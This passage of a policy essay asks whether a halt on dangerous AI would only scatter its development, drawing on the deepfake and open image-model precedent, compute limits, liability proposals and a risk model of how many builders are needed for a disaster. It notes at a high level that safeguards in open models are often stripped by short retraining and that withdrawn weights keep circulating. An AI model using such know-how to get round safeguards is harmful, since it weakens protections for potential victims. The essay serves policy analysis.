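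Their main evidence for deterrence is research on piracy, in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though anyone who kept looking could still find a free copy. The analogy is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative. The research also concerns how easily people find things, so it supports action by search engines and hubs more than safeguards inside a model.

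I think the reply is right about casual users but doesn't fully answer the objection. A misuser can either remove the safeguards from a guarded model or use an unguarded one, and will presumably choose whichever gives good enough pictures with less trouble. A safeguard therefore can't add more trouble than using the best unguarded alternative would. Because 1.5 was still available, the filtering of 2.0 can have delayed very few misusers.

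A safeguard would delay misuse for longer in a model that was clearly better than every unguarded one, since misusers would have to accept worse pictures or retrain the better model. The delay would end when a rival released an unguarded model of similar quality. Past releases give only a rough idea of how soon that might be. SDXL followed Stable Diffusion 2.0 after eight months, and Flux followed SDXL after another twelve. If the next strong model were unguarded, the delay might be about a year. It could be longer if several leading developers filtered their data, because few others can afford to train a competitive base model.

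During that time, the number of people who had to retrain the guarded model would depend on whether hubs hosted copies that others had already retrained. A beginner could download one of those copies and skip the work. If hubs removed them promptly, more people would have to retrain the model themselves or find someone willing to share a copy privately.

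## From image tools to dangerous AI: which parts of the precedent carry over

A safeguard in an open image model is useful until somebody releases an equally good model without one, and how soon that happens depends on how many people can afford to train such a model. How far the history of deepfakes applies to much more dangerous AI, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, also depends largely on how many people can afford to train it.

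The argument from precedent has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When companies and governments pressed deepfake and image-model communities to stop, the communities copied their tools and moved.
2. The communities around powerful AI resemble them.
3. A demand to halt dangerous AI would therefore scatter the work without ending it.

### Did the communities copy and move?

The premise is accurate about files, because withdrawing them did not eliminate the copies. Copies of DeepNude were widespread within five days of its withdrawal, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was back on the same hub just over a week after its removal. Archivists saved more than 5,000 of the models that Civitai had banned.

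The premise is less accurate about people. The incel forum lost seven-eighths of its posters when it left Reddit, LAION cleaned its dataset, and Civitai gave in to its card processors. Nobody knows how many hobbyists stopped. The premise describes a committed minority and anyone who happened to have a copy. That is enough for the argument if one committed person can cause the harm, but far from enough if the harm grows with the number of people involved.

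The premise also credits the communities with images that came from nudify services and Grok, which had owners who could have stopped.

The premise holds in a narrower form. Once many people have a file, some will keep using it whatever happens to the site where they found it. The history of deepfakes contains almost no test of the equivalent claim about something nobody has built yet.

### How alike the two situations are

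| | Face-swap and image tools | Powerful AI | Effect of the difference on a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to train from nothing | A day on one graphics card for an early face swap; a company's budget for an image model | Thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months | Much easier |
| Cost to adapt | Often under an hour | Hours or days on rented processors | Little |
| Cost to run | A home computer | A server for the largest models, a home computer for small ones | Slightly easier |
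| Dependence on base models | Nearly total since 2022 | Nearly total outside a small group of developers | Easier if those developers cooperate |
| Motive | Sexual interest, curiosity, praise, some money | Profit, lower costs, research, belief in openness | Mixed |
| Stigma | Strong | Weak | Harder |
| Visibility | Public posts, private production | Large data centres, private adaptation and use | Mixed |
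| Legality | Publishing NCII is often a crime; most tools are legal | Publishing weights is mostly legal | Harder |
| Harm | Grows with every image | May need only one success | Much harder |

The cost of training is the biggest difference in favour of a halt. Training a leading language model takes a data centre, a large supply of electricity and chips that few companies make. A government could order a fairly short list of companies not to train such a model.

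Much of that advantage disappears when one of those companies publishes its weights. Renting the processors for the longest retraining that O'Brien and colleagues tried would cost a hobbyist perhaps a hundred dollars. Their filtered models resisted it, but few developers filter so carefully, and a model that never had the knowledge filtered out would need less retraining.

So two very different groups make up the "community" around powerful AI. The second premise is roughly true of the many people who adapt published models, since they have a lot in common with the people who make LoRAs. It is false of the few companies that train base models, which have little in common with the members of r/deepfakes.

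Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. This is an average for general ability, so a particular dangerous skill might take more or less time to reach open models. But if the estimate holds, a government that waits for a closed model to demonstrate the skill would have about four months to act before people could download a similar model. By comparison, Congress passed the Take It Down Act more than seven years after Reddit banned r/deepfakes.

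#### Whose base models?

Hobbyists adapting image models depended on companies such as Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Much larger businesses now depend on other companies in the same way. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on American firms' use of Chinese open models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

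This dependence makes a halt easier only if the supplier's government wants one. The congressional report describes foreign reliance on Chinese models as a deliberate strategy of the Chinese state. If that is right, Beijing would give up something it values by stopping the releases. An American order could still bind Anysphere, but it couldn't withdraw the model Anysphere's product is built on.

Larger files would make a halt slightly easier. The largest open language models have about a trillion parameters, which take up roughly a terabyte at one byte each, compared with about four gigabytes for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fewer people will keep a copy of a file that large, but a few are enough to keep the model available. When Meta offered its LLaMA language model only to approved researchers in February 2023, somebody posted the weights through 4chan about a week later.

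#### Motive and stigma

People who made non-consensual intimate images (NCII) wanted what victims and legislators objected to, but hardly anyone who adapts a language model wants a catastrophe. A developer who comes to believe that a capability could kill them and others has a strong reason to stop. DeepNude's maker quit over a much smaller danger. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI hoped to develop ways of pacing AI "alongside other labs and the open-source community", so at least one large company thinks open developers might cooperate.

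The financial motive is stronger, though. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies pay for access over the internet. A company saving that much will lobby against a halt and may sue, but if it loses, it is more likely to obey than an anonymous 4chan user.

Stigma drove much of the action against deepfakes. Discord and Pornhub acted within hours of a reporter's question, and card processors pressed Civitai without waiting for a court. Open AI models, by contrast, are respectable. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, signed a letter urging the American government not to place undue limits on open weights, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* Some of the firms that would have to cut off open developers signed that letter. Without a law, card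 processors have no obvious reason to object to a hub offering a model unusually good at biology.

#### Visibility and law

A large training run is hard to hide because of its buildings and electricity use, but adapting or running a published model leaves far less to find. The congressional report warns that OpenRouter's figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because companies can run them uncounted on their own machines. Inspectors checking a halt would also have trouble detecting this private use, and might miss the users they most need to find.

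NCII laws mostly punish publication, which leaves evidence a victim can report. A ban on sharing dangerous models would have to cover the model file itself. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends that any licensing system include speech protections in case they do. xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's nudification law may show early how courts treat restrictions on AI tools. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open weights.

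### If Nvidia buys Hugging Face

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, may soon own the main hub, Hugging Face. It announced in September 2026 that it would buy the company for about $12.9 billion. The sale had not closed by 4 December, but the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the Justice Department has asked how the sale would affect competition, and in particular whether it would give Nvidia control of one of AI's main distribution channels.

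The hub has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to Nvidia figures reported by DW. If one company owned both the hub and much of the world's supply of AI chips, it would be an unusually powerful chokepoint. Nvidia already deals with governments over where it may sell its chips, so it has more to lose from defying a government than an independent hub does.

But Nvidia gains commercially when open models spread, because people who run their own models need chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the July letter and has promised to keep Hugging Face open to the whole industry. So while the purchase would make a legal order easier to carry out, it might make voluntary removals less likely. Neither would affect the copies that people already have.

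### Requests alone won't stop proliferation

Even people who fear the same dangers disagree about whether a halt would only scatter the work. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gives the most pessimistic answer. He expects that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work, would by default kill everyone if it surpassed them.

He argues that people can't escape the problem by deciding not to build AGI, because graphics chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer gaining that ability. If the strongest developers all held back, they would gain time, but weaker ones would eventually catch up unless hardware and software stopped improving everywhere.

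He thinks ordinary science could solve the technical problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he fears that developers will have to succeed on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

Deepfake tools developed much as his argument predicts. An early face swap needed hours of footage and a day of training, while some later tools needed only a single photograph and no skill. A maintainer who refused to help with pornography didn't hold the technology back for long. If Epoch AI's four-month lag applies to dangerous abilities, his figure of two years may even have been too high.

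But this is an argument only against relying on voluntary restraint, so someone who accepts all of it could still support an enforced halt. Yudkowsky called in 2023 for governments to shut down large training runs worldwide and track chip sales. The weakest step in his argument is the claim that chips are everywhere. Graphics cards are common, but one in a home computer can't train a leading model. The main uncertainty is how long that will stay true.

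### Duties along the whole supply chain

In February 2024 more than 300 researchers, campaigners and other public figures signed an open letter called *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*. The signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The letter proposed criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates or helps spread harmful deepfakes. It also called for laws requiring developers and distributors to prevent their products from creating harmful deepfakes, and holding these companies liable if their measures were "too easily circumvented".

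Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley and the letter's lead author, said in PR Newswire's *More Than 300 International Experts Release Open Letter* (2024) that deepfakes were already harming individuals, communities and democracy, and that governments had to act immediately against their proliferation. He presented the letter as a way for people around the world to support lawmakers trying to do this.

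Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, explains how liability could work even if most offenders escape. In TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, he says a researcher who builds a better deepfake system currently risks nothing by posting it online. A modest chance of punishment would change the decision to post. He compares this with the law on child abuse images, which punishes people who produce, distribute, host or view them.

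Others who want duties on the supply chain, including Miotti and Wasil in *Combatting deepfakes* (2024), stress that it begins with a small number of model developers. Bao Kham Chau and George He call these developers "landlords of creativity" and argue that they can prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else and should be liable for most of it. Their paper is summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Audio deepfakes and the regulation of the landlords of creativity* (2025).

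Much of the deepfake record supports this approach. Civitai changed its rules under pressure from card processors, after years of criticism had failed to change them. Sexual use is concentrated in a few open video models. People who had a company, a name or an income to protect usually gave in to pressure.

No safeguard in open image models yet reliably survives retraining, so a developer can't reliably meet a duty to prevent misuse. A strict court might therefore turn the letter's liability clause into a ban on releasing capable open image models. Supporters may welcome a ban, but they would have to defend it against objections from people who use the models lawfully.

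The other difficulty with liability is that a company can compensate the victims of a fake video, but would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims of a disaster that killed a million people. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters such disasters less than the harm would justify. Leahy seems to recognise that liability isn't enough, since he proposes a moratorium on AGI. He chose to start with deepfakes because nearly everyone agrees that they are bad. That is sensible politics, but it also means that a victory over deepfakes would be little evidence that legislators can act when powerful companies disagree.

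### Judging a release by the risk it adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask what an open model lets people do that they couldn't already do with a search engine, older software or a closed model. They call the difference marginal risk. To estimate it, an assessor names a specific threat, sets out the existing dangers and defences, and looks for evidence that open models increase the danger. The assessor then considers how easily society could adapt its defences.

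"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found too little research on several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, to establish how much risk open models added. It did find that open models had worsened the problem of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery, one of its worked examples.

The best argument for this test is that restrictions have drawbacks whether or not they prevent any harm. Civitai's ban on pictures of hypnosis, for example, protected no real person. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and rejects the belief that open models are riskier than equally powerful closed ones. It argues that open models let more people find solutions to problems and make it harder for a government to control access to information. It also notes that some of the most outspoken critics of open models sell closed ones.

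The Grok case supports the Cato Institute's position in one way, because a closed model produced the largest known burst of sexualized images. But it also counts against that position, because xAI restricted Grok within weeks, which it couldn't have done if millions of people had been running their own copies. An open model and an equally powerful closed one may therefore cause the same harm on the first day but very different amounts a year later.

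Another problem with the test is that its baseline rises with each release. Suppose ten companies each release a model slightly more dangerous than the one before. Each model adds little to what was already available, so all ten pass, although the tenth is far more dangerous than the first. Assessors could avoid this by comparing every model with what was available at a fixed earlier date, or by setting a limit on total risk.

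Evidence can also come too late. Researchers knew that open image models added to NCII because people had already used them for it, and by then nobody could recall the weights. For a capability that might kill many people, an assessor would have to rely on pre-release evaluations and accept some false alarms. Applied that way, the test would be strictest for the first open model with a new dangerous ability and fairly loose for the tenth.

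### Computing power as the exception

In the same interview, Leahy makes the case that the precedent is weak, based on the cost of training. He proposes an international agreement to limit the size of new computers and the amount of computing used in AI experiments. He argues that computing use is easy to measure, that the supply chain for chips and skilled staff is narrow, and that very few companies can run the largest experiments. He thinks Microsoft would comply if it were legally required to report its experiments and keep them under the limit.

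The history of Stable Diffusion supports his argument more strongly than face swaps alone did. Hobbyists who disliked version 2.0 stayed with 1.5 or waited for another company's model instead of training a rival from scratch, so in this one respect a company could have held back the whole hobby by releasing nothing.

His assumption that the companies capable of frontier experiments were all in "law-abiding western countries" is out of date. Chinese developers now supply most of the open models that Americans use through OpenRouter. A limit on computing would need either China's agreement or enough control over chips to work without it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

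The limit would also have to fall over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a limit that covers ten companies in one year might miss a hundred a few years later. Leahy calls the limit a first step to gain time. His proposal is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning because computing is scarce enough to make a halt possible for now, but a halt becomes harder as computing gets cheaper.

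### When one success is enough

With NCII, a halt that stops 90% of the activity prevents roughly 90% of the harm. A capability that could cause a disaster in one person's hands behaves differently. Suppose that N builders each have a chance p of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%:

| Builders | Expected number of disasters | Chance of at least one |
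|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |

Each step down the table removes 90% of the builders and 90% of the expected disasters. If the harm from disasters adds up, as it does with NCII, every step is equally effective. If what matters is whether a first disaster happens at all, going from 1,000 builders to 100 still leaves the chance of one above 50%, while going from 10 to 1 cuts that chance by about 90%.

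A government that wanted to keep the chance of disaster below 5% could allow only five builders. It would have to stop half of them if there were 10 to begin with, but 99.5% if there were 1,000, which no ban in the deepfake record came close to doing. This is the strongest argument for acting while a capability is still expensive, because the same imperfect enforcement then leaves far fewer people able to cause a disaster.

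The calculation overstates the benefit of a halt in one respect, because it assumes that the people who stop are as dangerous as those who continue. The members who left after the Reddit bans were the casual ones. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 builders are careful, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, and the other 100 are reckless, each with a 5.5% chance. The average is still 1%. If only the careful builders obey, the expected number of disasters falls from 10 to 5.5, and the chance of at least one is still 99.7%.

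Assuming independence may exaggerate the danger, because builders who adapt the same base model share its abilities and limits. In the extreme case, either all of their versions are catastrophic or none is, so the chance of catastrophe stays at 1% however many builders there are, and only the base model would be worth controlling.

If the 1% risk is annual, ten builders working for ten years are as dangerous as 100 builders working for one, with a 63% chance of disaster. A halt that leaves ten builders in place gives people time to develop a defence or stop the rest, but the risk keeps accumulating if they do neither.

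### Conditional predictions

The percentages below are judgements about what would follow if a government took each step. They don't estimate how likely the step is.

1. If American and European authorities order hubs to delete a popular model that has been public for at least a month, a determined searcher will still find a working copy a month later. Confidence: 97%. DeepNude and Stable Diffusion 1.5 both returned much faster than that.

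2. If the hubs keep deleting copies for a year, fewer than half as many people will use the model as would have without the order. Confidence: 60%. Reddit prevented banned forums from regrouping there by repeatedly closing their copies, and casual members tend not to follow a group elsewhere. Private use by companies is the main reason for doubt.

3. If governments ask card processors and hosting companies to stop serving hubs that share general-purpose open models, but pass no law, most large suppliers will refuse. Confidence: 85%. Payment pressure changed Civitai's rules within weeks, but it drew on a stigma that open language models don't have.

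4. If a developer publishes the weights of a leading image model with built-in safeguards, somebody will publish a version without them within a month. Confidence: 90%. Safeguards in open image models have mostly failed after a short period of retraining. For a language model trained without dangerous biology, the confidence that somebody will restore the missing ability within six months is only 50%, because the tests disagree and the missing material is harder to replace.

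5. If the United States alone stops its companies from publishing weights, a foreign open model will match the best closed American model of that day within a year. Confidence: 85%. This follows from the four-month lag, with an allowance for the gap to widen.

6. If the United States and China both enforce a limit on large training runs before anyone has published a model with the dangerous ability, no volunteer group will train one from scratch in the following two years. Confidence: 85%. Image-model hobbyists depended on companies for their base models even when they disliked what the companies released. An unexpected gain in efficiency could make this wrong.

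7. If the same limit comes a year after a model with that ability has become a free download, more than 100 people or groups will still be able to use it. Confidence: 95%. No company or government in the deepfake record recalled a widely downloaded file, and with 100 holders at a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one disaster would already be 63%.
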